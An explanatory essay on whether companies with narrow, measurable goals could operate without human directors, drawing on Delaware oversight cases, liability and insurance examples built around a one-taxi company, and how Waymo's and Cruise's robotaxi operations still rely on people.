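# Can companies with narrow goals run without human directors?

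## What a board of directors does, and what counts as a narrow goal

A board of directors is the group of people with ultimate legal authority over a company. Its members set the company's aims, appoint and oversee the managers who run it from day to day, and are accountable when something goes wrong. As AI systems take over more of the work of running companies, lawyers and legislators have begun to ask whether some companies could do without human directors. The most likely candidates are companies with simple, measurable aims.

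A taxi company could use self-driving cars and have software set the fares, send each car to its next passenger, and book cars into an automated workshop when their brake pads wear thin. Even with no office staff, the company's three directors would still have work to do, because the software mostly takes over tasks that boards don't perform.

### Owners, directors and managers

A corporation's owners are its shareholders. The owners of a limited liability company, or LLC, a more flexible form of business, are called members. Owners put up the money and take the profit, but owning shares in a corporation does not entitle them to run it. Many American companies incorporate in the state of Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the shares can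 normally vote directors out, with or without a reason. Managers, whom the statute calls officers, make the daily decisions under the board. In a typical large American company, nearly all the directors apart from the chief executive come from outside the business.

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they put into it but do not owe its debts. Suppose one of the taxis injures a cyclist and a court awards $5 million in damages, but the company has only $1 million. The cyclist cannot normally collect the other $4 million from the shareholders. Lawyers call a company with too few assets to pay such an award judgment-proof. According to *Self-Driving Corporations?* (Armour and Eidenmüller, 2020), limited liability helps companies raise capital and lets investors spread their money over risky ventures, but it also gives owners a reason to take risks whose losses fall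 on others. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and reach the owners' own assets, but they do so mainly when owners have abused the corporate form.

### The board's four jobs

A board's first task is to choose the company's goal. Allen, the judge in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), named the kinds of act a board must authorise itself: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Most other decisions never reach the directors. In the taxi company, software can find the fare that brings in the most money this month, but somebody must first decide whether to aim for that, for market share in five years, or for a loss-making service to the outer suburbs that will please the city when the licence comes up for renewal.

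The board also oversees the people who pursue the goal. Directors depend on what others tell them rather than inspecting the work themselves, and the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Directors therefore oversee mostly by making sure they get the right reports and by acting on any problems reported.

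A board also handles exceptions, which are situations that the company's stated goal and rules do not settle. Caremark, the health-care company in Allen's case, faced several at once in 1995. Prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and the board had to decide whether the company should plead guilty to mail fraud. A target for revenue or for patients treated would not have settled that question. The board accepted a deal under which the company would plead guilty, pay heavy fines and damages, and keep its place in the public insurance programmes that supplied much of its revenue. Private insurers then made their own claims, and in March 1996 the board approved a further settlement of $98.5 million.

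The fourth job is to answer for the company to courts, regulators and creditors. Limited liability makes this job more important because it shields the owners. Armour and Eidenmüller say the personal liability of a company's managers is one of the key checks on risk-taking at other people's expense. They argue that this check disappears once an algorithm alone controls the company, because no human made the decision.

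### The duty of oversight

A director is a fiduciary, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as a person who holds power for another's benefit. Directors owe the company care and loyalty. When courts apply the duty of care, they follow the business judgment rule and do not ask whether a decision was wise. According to Allen, directors are not liable even for a decision that a judge or jury thinks stupid, if they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company. But much of the harm that companies do does not follow from any board decision, and three Delaware cases address directors' liability for that kind of harm.

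Caremark had about 7,000 employees and ninety branches, and the referral payments cost it some $250 million. Shareholders sued its directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, for failing to supervise the staff. Both sides agreed to settle, so Allen had only to judge whether the settlement was fair. He approved it and thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached any duty. But he also said that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system, even when they have no grounds for suspicion. The system should give managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance. He left its level of detail to the directors' judgment.

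Ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter (Holland, 2006), the Delaware Supreme Court took up the same question for AmSouth, a bank. AmSouth had paid about $50 million in fines and penalties over alleged breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, a law against money laundering (Richards, Layton & Finger, *The AmSouth Litigation*, 2006). The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against fifteen present and former directors. It held that directors face liability only if they "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it (Cleary Gottlieb, *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*). Either way, a claimant must show that the directors were knowingly neglecting their duties, and such neglect is a breach of loyalty (Compliance Week).

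The third case, the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In early 2015 the company suffered an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. It recalled every product, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the court's opinion. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the shareholder who sued alleged that none had reached the board, and found no mention of them in its minutes, according to VanHofwegen's case brief of *Marchand v. Barnhill*. A lower court dismissed the suit, but *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously revived it. On the facts alleged, the board was at fault for having no reasonable system to monitor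 what the court called "mission critical" issues. Armour and Eidenmüller read the decision as making this duty non-delegable, so the board itself must have some mechanism for oversight, whatever the managers do.

LexPlug's case brief *Marchand II v. Barnhill* notes that ice cream was Blue Bell's only product. The court did not treat this narrow business as a reason for lighter oversight. If anything, having a single product made it clear which risk the directors should have been watching.

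Armour and Eidenmüller say that liability for poor oversight would have no effect without directors. The duty can't simply be transferred to software, because the Delaware test depends on good faith and on what the directors knew. An algorithm, they observe, acts in neither good nor bad faith; it optimises the goal that someone gave it. Yet a company without this duty may lose less than this suggests. The court did not hold a director liable in any of these three decisions, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats Allen's remark that the claim is possibly the hardest in corporation law to win. Armour and Eidenmüller also call the traditional case for compulsory human directors weak, and doubt that a duty of mere good faith gives directors much reason to take compliance seriously. The better argument for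 the duty is what boards do to avoid a lawsuit. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), for instance, concluded from Marchand that boards should document their discussions of operations, compliance and finances. Such habits may well prevent harm, but we can't tell how much from three court opinions.

### Four degrees of removal

"A company without people" can mean one with no human workers, no human managers, no human directors or no human owners. A company can reach each of these stages without reaching the next.

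The taxi company has no human workers once the cars drive themselves and machines clean, charge and repair them. A human chief executive may still set the fares and choose which districts to serve. If software makes those decisions, the company has no human managers either, but its three directors still meet every quarter, read the software's reports and can replace it. If the directors then leave and nobody replaces them, a shareholder still owns the company, draws the profit and can sell the cars. The company has no human owners only when no person holds a stake in it, directly or through another company.

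A company could automate its management before the work being managed. For example, software could manage a taxi company that employs two hundred human drivers. Delaware's statute requires every director to be a human being, but in practice a nominal director may hold the post while an AI system makes the decisions.

The first two stages leave the board's four jobs in place. Losing the workers changes little for the directors, but losing the managers makes oversight harder because the directors must judge a system they probably did not build and may not understand. At the third stage, the jobs pass to the owner, the software or nobody. An owner who pays attention can still choose the goal and deal with exceptions. At the fourth stage, no one still has both the right and the motive to change a goal that has turned out badly.

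### Narrow goals and two kinds of tight coupling

A narrow goal is confined to one line of business and can largely be measured with a few numbers. Examples include completing taxi rides, making a trading profit and filing tax returns correctly. A university has no such goal, because it teaches, does research and awards degrees, and no small set of numbers covers all three.

Armour and Eidenmüller argue that an AI system could run a company well if the company's activity is limited enough and the system excels at the decisions required, even if it remains worse than people at many other things. They add that a goal is easier to specify when it has one financial dimension. German law, by contrast, requires the management board of a stock corporation to act in the company's best interests. To turn that phrase into instructions for an algorithm, someone would have to decide which aims count,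 over what period, and which takes priority when two conflict.

A narrow goal is easiest to hand over when the owner's aims rise and fall together, because one measure then tracks most of what the owner wants. In the taxi company, shorter waits bring more passengers and more revenue, and the revenue pays for more cars, which shorten the waits further. The owner can therefore learn a good deal about the other aims by tracking completed rides.

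The coupling can fail in ways that don't show up in the measure. At Blue Bell, poor food safety eventually hurt sales, when the recall emptied the shops, but the board could not have seen the problem in sales figures before the outbreak came to light. The measure can also be false. Allen cites Kidder, Peabody, an investment bank whose senior managers lost their posts after it emerged that one highly paid trader's phantom trades had led to large losses. Aims may also be coupled for the owner but not for everyone else. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property with care. It hired traders and cut its inspectors. Losses on risky buildings rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, and the public bore the extra fires and explosions.

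Tight coupling has an older, different meaning in the study of accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its parts affect each other so quickly that errors spread before anyone can step in. His definition, which Hidden Cove's *When Accidents Are Normal* reproduces, is that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". A company with tightly coupled goals is easier to direct from a distance, but it is harder to rescue if it is also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

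*Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of a tightly coupled system: processing cannot wait, steps must follow one order, only one method reaches the goal, and buffers help only if the designers built them in. A loosely coupled system tolerates delay and improvisation, as when a university finds a substitute for an absent teacher. Perrow's second variable is complexity, the chance that parts will interact in ways nobody foresaw. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even when they cannot contain it. The accidents that Perrow called normal, which are rare but impossible to design away, require both tight coupling and complexity.

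A taxi fleet looks fairly loose by these signs. If one car breaks down, another can collect the passenger, and a car in trouble can often pull over. Shared software makes the fleet tighter, because a faulty update can reach every car at once.

Trading is the harder case. Its goal is about as narrow as a business goal can be, because profit is a single number that a computer can update after every transaction. But the entry lists banking and financial systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. One program's sale can push down a price, which can trigger sales by other programs, and those sales change the conditions under which the first program trades again. A board works much more slowly. The compliance committee that Caremark agreed to create had to meet at least four times a year, which is often enough to learn from such a failure but not to stop one in progress.

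Faster software solves only part of the problem. Perrow saw a dilemma in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling requires immediate, central decisions, while complexity requires judgment from people close enough to understand an unexpected combination of small faults. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators followed their training and made matters worse. The insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident may have saved the rest of the core. A trading firm that is losing money every second cannot wait two hours, so it must set loss limits and have a way to shut down before it makes its first trade.

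## A company that owns one self-driving taxi

Armour and Eidenmüller expect the first companies without human directors to be much smaller than a taxi fleet. In their main example, a taxi business puts each car into its own company, and software runs both the company and the car. The software takes orders, decides where the taxi goes next and bills the passengers. Armour and Eidenmüller call such a company a self-driving subsidiary, because another company owns it and an algorithm runs it.

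### Why the first cases would be small

In 2020, most working machine learning systems learned from large sets of examples, so they suited questions that come up often and in much the same form, such as where to send an empty taxi on a rainy Friday evening. Armour and Eidenmüller thought that most decisions reaching top executives were too rare and too specific to one firm for software to learn in this way, so they concluded that the AI of the day would not replace those executives.

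A company that does very little can mostly avoid decisions such as how to respond to a lawsuit or a takeover bid. The taxi company may go years without facing either, while making thousands of quick choices about prices and routes. Software that makes those quick choices better than people do could run the company well even if it handled the rarer decisions poorly.

Their other example, mentioned only in passing, is the securitisation vehicle. A bank sells 10,000 car loans to a company that exists only to hold them. The company pays for the loans by selling bonds, then collects the borrowers' payments and passes them to the bondholders in an order that the contracts fix. This example fits the argument even better than the taxi does, because the contracts settle nearly every routine decision in advance. Such a company is also less dangerous to strangers. Its losses fall mainly on investors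 who chose to buy its bonds, while a taxi can injure someone who never dealt with the company that owns it.

The idea is older than their article. Vivek Haldar's essay *The Automatic Corporation* dates from March 2014, and The Browser's *Browser Daily Newsletter 1263* (2014) listed it under the 17th of that month. Haldar described a company as a feedback loop that proposes products, sells them, learns from the results and adjusts, usually to maximise profit. He saw no reason why software could not do all of this. He expected automatic companies to start in narrow domains, where the range of possible products and the measure of success are both simple, and then move into harder ones.

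Haldar also predicted "a smattering" of small automatic companies by the end of the decade. As that decade ended, Armour and Eidenmüller found software for particular business functions but none that managed a whole company. Even in Haldar's finished version, an engineer leaves the company to run itself but gets a phone alert if something goes badly wrong. The engineer would therefore still handle exceptions, which is one of a board's four jobs. Haldar considered the objection that such a company would make only small improvements, and answered that it could spend part of its budget on unrelated products. But that would make the business more complex and therefore harder to automate.

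Another difficulty is that a single taxi produces little data. According to Armour and Eidenmüller, small firms usually have to buy AI tools from a vendor that pools data from many clients. The one-taxi company would therefore probably run the same program as thousands of others, and outsiders would have made most of the important design choices.

Lawyers still disagree about how close this is. Armour and Eidenmüller called the self-driving corporation "visible on the horizon". Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, wrote that it had not yet arrived, although AI could already perform some management tasks. The Max Planck Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) describes Karl Döding's dissertation on whether German law would have to change before an AI could sit on a corporate board. The institute expects AI agents that can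 make decisions in a company's name in the "not-too-distant future". These views differ partly because Jung was writing about stock corporations in general, and a subsidiary with one car is a much easier case.

### From conflicts of interest to written goals

Much of company law deals with a conflict between owners, who want profit, and managers, who may prefer higher pay, an easier life or a bigger company to run. Economists call the owners' losses from this conflict agency costs, and include in them what owners spend on watching their managers. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that an algorithm has no such interests and pursues whatever goal it has precisely and thoroughly, so the main problem becomes choosing the goal.

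A bad goal is more dangerous when it is precise. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want a self-driving corporation to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise its short-term share price. A human manager with a bonus tied to the share price might still hold back out of fear or conscience, but a program that optimises a formula takes account only of what the formula contains.

A written goal also helps anyone trying to govern the company, because outsiders can read and debate it before the company starts work. The business judgment rule gives human managers wide discretion, partly because nobody could write down in advance what they should do in every case. Armour and Eidenmüller doubt that legislators will, or should, give the same discretion to an algorithm whose goal someone can specify exactly.

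The old conflict remains, however, because the people who choose, set up and test the software have their own interests. Armour and Eidenmüller concede that total agency costs may only change form. A vendor that earns a fee on every ride has a reason to supply software that maximises rides rather than profit. Armour and Eidenmüller's claim about faithful algorithms also fits some kinds of software better than others. A dispatch program that searches for the highest-scoring schedule does pursue the goal its designers wrote, but a system that has learned its behaviour from examples may have learned a slightly different goal.

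### What the goal leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer a way to test whether a narrow goal is safe to delegate. They study a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a factory worker who must both produce goods and look after a machine.

A simple version of their model needs only two quantities. Let *p* be the hours the worker spends on production and *c* the hours spent on care of the machine. The employer pays *a* euros for each hour's output and nothing for care, which nobody can measure. If the worker minds only the total number of hours, the worker will choose *p* and *c* to maximise

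*a* × *p* − *C*(*p* + *c*),

where *C* is the personal cost of working that long. Moving an hour from care to production raises the worker's pay by *a* and leaves the cost unchanged, so the machine gets no care at all. Raising *a* may produce longer hours, but it will not produce any care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model also includes errors in measurement and workers who dislike risk, but they point out that the result does not depend on dislike of risk. A conflict can also arise because the employer cannot observe the whole benefit of the work well enough to base pay on it. This matters for software, which does not get tired or dislike risk but still has to divide scarce resources, and will give them to whatever its goal measures.

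A taxi's scarce resource is time. Suppose the car can work 20 hours a day and earns 25 euros an hour, and that one hour of cleaning and inspection each day would prevent 40 euros of later repairs. Software that maximises fares will drive for all 20 hours and collect 500 euros. Stopping for that hour would cost 25 euros in fares but save 40 in repairs, so skipping it loses the owner 15 euros a day, or almost 5,500 a year. If the software instead maximises fares minus repair bills, and can predict those bills, it will stop for the cleaning and inspection.

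People can also cheat on a measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her geography students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well. If *a* is zero, the worker gains nothing by neglecting the machine. But a fixed wage works only if the worker will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. A program that only maximises a formula cannot work without one. An AI agent that follows written instructions is more like the salaried worker, if its training has given it sensible habits.

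Holmstrom and Milgrom's other solutions are easier to apply to the taxi. They find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The owner could let one program maximise fares, pay a separate workshop a flat fee to inspect the car, and give the workshop the power to take it off the road. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat rules as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure, so the owner could require an inspection every 10,000 kilometres, whatever the effect on fares.

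Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong rewards for output are safer when the worker also owns the equipment and so loses money when it loses value. This helps explain why franchisees have strong incentives while the managers of identical company-owned shops get no incentive pay. Software cannot own the taxi, but its goal can include the car's resale value. Most assets are hard to value, but the used-car market makes it fairly easy to value a car.

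A narrow business can therefore avoid the problem for anything that soon shows up in its accounts, such as fares, repairs, fines and the value of the car. The problem remains for harm to other people and for rare events. Armour and Eidenmüller call the tendency to watch what is easy to count and neglect long-term risks and effects on outsiders "dashboard myopia". If the taxi has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious crash, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the yearly risk were half as large, the chance would be 95%. The owner can therefore learn very little from a clean ten-year record about which of these risks the taxi carries.

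### A crash that costs two million euros

Even an owner who knew the exact risk might not pay to reduce it. Suppose the company has assets of 40,000 euros, mostly the car, and the crash would do 2 million euros of harm. If the chance of the crash is 1% a year, the expected harm is 20,000 euros a year. But limited liability means the company can lose no more than its 40,000 euros, so its expected loss is only 400 euros a year.

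Suppose that a precaution, such as more frequent sensor checks, would cost 5,000 euros a year and halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by 10,000 euros, twice its cost, but the company's own expected loss by only 200 euros. Software that maximises the company's profit would decline it, and so would a human owner who cared only about profit. The company would need at least 1 million euros at stake, 25 times what it owns, for the precaution to pay for itself, because half of one percent of a million is 5,000.

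Whether the taxis get the precaution can depend on how the business divides its assets. A single company with 100 such taxis would have 4 million euros and could pay for a 2-million-euro crash in full. The precaution would save it roughly 10,000 euros per car, so it would equip all 100. If its owner splits it into 100 companies, the precaution saves each one only 200 euros, so none of them takes it, even though the cars and software are the same.

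Armour and Eidenmüller acknowledge that judgment-proof companies are an old problem, but think autonomous software could make it much worse by leaving no human manager who might have to pay. Suppose the taxi company has a salaried manager with 300,000 euros in savings, whom a court could order to cover unpaid damages. The precaution reduces the manager's own expected loss by 1,500 euros a year, and the company pays for it, so the manager will want to buy it even though it reduces the owner's profit. Company law usually tries to reduce such conflicts between managers and owners, but here the conflict protects the people on the street. An owner can weaken that protection by insuring the manager or hiring someone with less to lose, but replacing the manager with software that faithfully serves the owner removes it altogether.

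In a 2019 summary of their argument, Armour and Eidenmüller say that the parent company's investors might still be able to hold its directors responsible for automating the subsidiary. That would not help people the subsidiary injures, who would find no human inside it to hold responsible. Such subsidiaries could therefore be attractive as a way to avoid liability.

In *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, Watson (2021) sees the change as less radical. She argues that business corporations have been separate from human beings since the 17th century, when developments in the English East India Company led boards to serve the shareholders' capital rather than the shareholders themselves. Human directors already work under tight constraints, so she asks whether replacing them with AI would make much difference. The taxi example partly supports her, since a profit-seeking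 human owner and profit-seeking software make the same choice. But a human manager also has savings and a reputation to protect, which can lead to a different choice.

### Compulsory insurance

Armour and Eidenmüller would require a self-driving corporation to buy liability insurance. The law would set minimum cover, possibly different for each line of business, and could bar companies from registering without proof of it. If an insurer covers the whole 2 million euros and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is 20,000 euros a year without the precaution and 10,000 with it, so the company can now save 10,000 euros by spending 5,000 on the precaution.

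The table gives the company's expected yearly cost, including the precaution where it buys it, and leaves out the insurer's own expenses and profit.

| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Company's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No insurance | €400 | €5,200 | Declines it |
| Full insurance at one price for every taxi | €20,000 | €25,000 | Declines it |
| Full insurance priced to each taxi's risk | €20,000 | €15,000 | Buys it |

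The middle row shows why the price must depend on the risk. With a single price for every taxi, injured people get their money, but the company loses even the small reason it had to take care. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar point by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz, that people with fire insurance on their homes have too little reason to prevent fires, so it may make sense for a government to subsidise fire extinguishers.

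The company's choice also depends on the minimum cover the law requires. If the minimum were only 500,000 euros, the precaution would save the company 2,500 euros in premiums and 200 euros in its own expected loss, and the company would still decline it. In this example, the company would take the precaution only if the cover reached about 960,000 euros. A lower minimum would help to compensate people after a crash but would not make crashes less likely.

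Armour and Eidenmüller argue that private insurers know their markets well enough to price these risks better than government agencies can. This seems plausible for taxis. An insurer with 10,000 similar cars would expect about 100 serious crashes a year at the higher risk and 50 at the lower, so it could tell within a year which risk was correct, while a single owner could not tell in ten. It would know much less about a new kind of business with no record of accidents. Insuring more cars that run the same software also would not spread the risk of a faulty update, which would cost 2 billion euros if it led to a thousand crashes at 2 million each.

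Some companies would also close if they had to buy insurance. A taxi that earns 12,000 euros a year before insurance looks profitable while strangers carry the risk. With insurance and the precaution, the company would pay 15,000 euros and lose 3,000. On these figures it should close, because the taxi earns less than its total cost to the company and everyone else. Most countries already require car owners to insure, so a real taxi company would rarely face this exact choice. The proposal would change more in industries where insurance is not compulsory.

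### The other remedies

Insurance depends on a rule about who is liable. Armour and Eidenmüller lean towards strict liability, under which the company pays for unlawful harm by its algorithm even if no one was careless. The alternative is negligence, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts may find it very hard to say what reasonable care means for an algorithm, and a company that took care would owe nothing to the people it still injured. Strict liability also makes a company consider both how carefully to carry on a risky activity and how much of it to do, but Armour and Eidenmüller accept that it gives companies less reason to innovate.

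Neither rule would give the uninsured taxi company enough reason to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 200 euros. Under negligence, taking the precaution might free it from liability altogether, but that would save it only 400 euros.

Armour and Eidenmüller place liability on the company that uses the algorithm rather than on its vendor. They reason that the company chooses, specifies and deploys the software, and can therefore prevent failures most cheaply. This reasoning fits their own main example badly, because they say in a footnote that the manufacturer can prevent self-driving car accidents most cheaply. A one-taxi company with rented software and no staff can control the car's working hours and how often it is inspected, but has little chance to correct its driving. It makes sense to hold the company liable for failures in scheduling or inspection,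 but liability for crashes caused by faulty driving software seems to belong with the manufacturer.

Armour and Eidenmüller also propose a permitted range of corporate goals. The founders would declare that the controlling algorithm pursues a goal within the range, and the company would face compulsory closure if it left the range. The registrar would not judge whether a particular business was socially acceptable, because they think such discretion would create uncertainty and discourage risky but profitable investment. The rule could stop a company from running a nuclear plant to raise its share price quickly. It would do little to protect the cyclist, because earning a profit from lawful taxi rides would surely be a permitted goal, and a company with that goal would decline the precaution. Someone would also have to check after each software update that the algorithm still pursued the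 declared goal.

Minimum capital is a more familiar way to protect creditors, but Armour and Eidenmüller reject it as a main remedy. They argue that a company may have already lost this capital by the time a crisis comes. Setting the minimum very high would keep new firms out. The taxi company would need a million euros in assets before a precaution that costs 5,000 euros a year was worth taking, whereas insurance priced to risk would make the same precaution worthwhile for 10,000 euros a year in premiums.

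The last remedy is to make shareholders pay the people their company injures. Armour and Eidenmüller consider unlimited liability in proportion to each shareholding. After a 2-million-euro crash, the taxi company's assets would leave 1.96 million euros unpaid, and someone with a tenth of the shares would owe 196,000. This works well when a solvent parent owns all 100 taxi companies, because it puts the parent's money back at risk and undoes the effect of splitting the fleet. It works badly when the owner is poor or hard to find. A sole shareholder with 500,000 euros would still save too little from the precaution to make it worth buying, and owners can hide behind chains of foreign companies. Armour and Eidenmüller prefer compulsory insurance partly because it does not depend on finding the owner.

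### Choosing where to register

A country that imposes these rules may lose companies to one that does not. Armour and Eidenmüller expect governments to compete for AI investment by relaxing their rules, at least in the short run. To stop firms from avoiding local rules by registering abroad, some countries apply the law of the place where a company is managed day to day. But a company managed by software can arrange for that place to be wherever it registers. Armour and Eidenmüller think it naive to rely on voluntary cooperation between states. They expect binding common rules only within bodies such as the European Union, and suggest model laws for everyone else.

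Argentina offers some early support for the forecast. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, President Javier Milei has introduced legislation for a "non-human corporation" that he says would not need human shareholders. *Is Argentina's AI Corporation Law Terrifying or an Opportunity for Extreme Good?*, a blog post by Nick Stevens (2026), lists unregulated AI and a low corporate tax rate as the other parts of the plan. The plan looks like an attempt to attract companies that can move between countries, but one country's proposal does not show that others will follow.

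The threat also depends on the business. A taxi has to drive on a city's streets, and the city can refuse a licence to any car without enough insurance, wherever its owner is registered. A securitisation vehicle doesn't need to operate in a particular place, so it can move much more easily to a country with weaker requirements.

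## Robotaxi fleets and the people who still run them

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars without human drivers. It is a limited liability company with a corporate parent, roughly the legal form of the self-driving subsidiary that Armour and Eidenmüller imagined. But a large human organisation supports the cars, and software makes only some of the company's decisions.

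In February 2026 Waymo's fleet had 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had grown by June, when Waymo recalled the software in up to 3,871 vehicles, according to a letter from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In September Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the new total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

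### One ride and one working day

A ride begins when a passenger enters a destination in the app. Software quotes a fare, picks a car and plans a route. The car's driving system controls the steering, the brakes and everything else that has to happen in real time. If a badly parked van blocks the lane, the system may send a request for advice to a human assistant while it keeps searching for its own way past. After the passenger gets out, an assistant may check that the car is empty and clean.

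Much of the public information about these assistants comes from letters that self-driving companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, and Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied for Waymo. McNamara says the assistants work overlapping shifts, such as 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. He says they are a small part of the staff who support the fleet, who also include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, depot staff who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards, and professional drivers who test the technology.

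| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How to drive, second by second | Software in the car |
| Which car to send, and at what fare | Dispatch and pricing software |
| What to do in an ambiguous scene | Software, sometimes with a human assistant's advice |
| What to do after a collision | The car pulls over; a human team deals with police, passengers and towing |
| Cleaning, repair and recovery of stuck cars | Depot staff, mechanics and roadside crews |
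| Whether new software is safe enough to release | Engineers and safety managers |
| When to suspend service, and which cities to enter | Managers and executives |
| What to tell regulators | Executives and other company representatives |

Software makes the decisions that come up thousands of times an hour, while people make the rare ones, most of which affect every car in a city or the whole fleet.

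### How remote assistance works

The driving system sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, even if it could proceed without help. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant picks an answer or suggests a path. The driving system checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and can follow it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's published examples, an assistant proposed a path around an obstacle, and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path. The exchange usually takes seconds, and McNamara says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

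Waymo's remote assistants do not drive the cars. The company has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its staff more control. It told Senator Markey in a letter that remote operators can drive a car directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora's trucks have to stay safe even if no assistant replies, for example by pulling off the freeway.

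Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. Its fleet of 3,000 vehicles works out to about 43 per assistant, though each assistant covers fewer when some cars are parked. Waymo keeps its actual ratio confidential. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employs 70 remote operators, but a service that runs day and night must employ several times as many people as it has on duty.

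Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride, including time spent waiting for requests, while a taxi driver is busy for the whole ride. This figure is an upper limit, and the actual help per ride could be far less, but outsiders cannot check. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies that received the senator's questions refused to disclose how often their assistants step in.

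About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence rather than an American one. Signals between them and the cars take about 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for the American centres. Markey's office considers this a safety risk. The delay matters much less for answering a query from a stopped car than it would for steering. Unfamiliarity with American road rules seems the more serious worry.

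Like a board, assistants handle exceptions, but only small ones. An assistant can tell a car how to get past a fallen tree, but if a storm has brought down trees all over the city, someone else has to decide whether the cars should be out.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until the autumn of 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

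This part of the failure was in the driving. The software followed a rule to pull over after a collision, which is sensible after most minor ones, but it didn't detect that someone was under the car. Better sensing, or a rule to stay put after hitting a pedestrian, could have prevented the dragging.

The failure that ended the business was in how people at Cruise dealt with regulators, not in how its cars drove. Cruise employees met regulators the next day and did not tell them about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had intended to let the full video show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it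 concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. The chief executive resigned in November.

Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. These penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent billions on the company. Losing the permits and the public's trust did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A company whose goal took only expected fines into account would have badly undervalued candour.

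People made Cruise's incomplete disclosure, so the case does not show that a human board would have done better than a program. A program that automatically sent the regulator the full video after a collision would have served Cruise well. Such a program is easy to specify for crashes, but it is much harder to write one that recognises which of a company's many other problems a regulator would want to hear about.

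### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes asked a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed.

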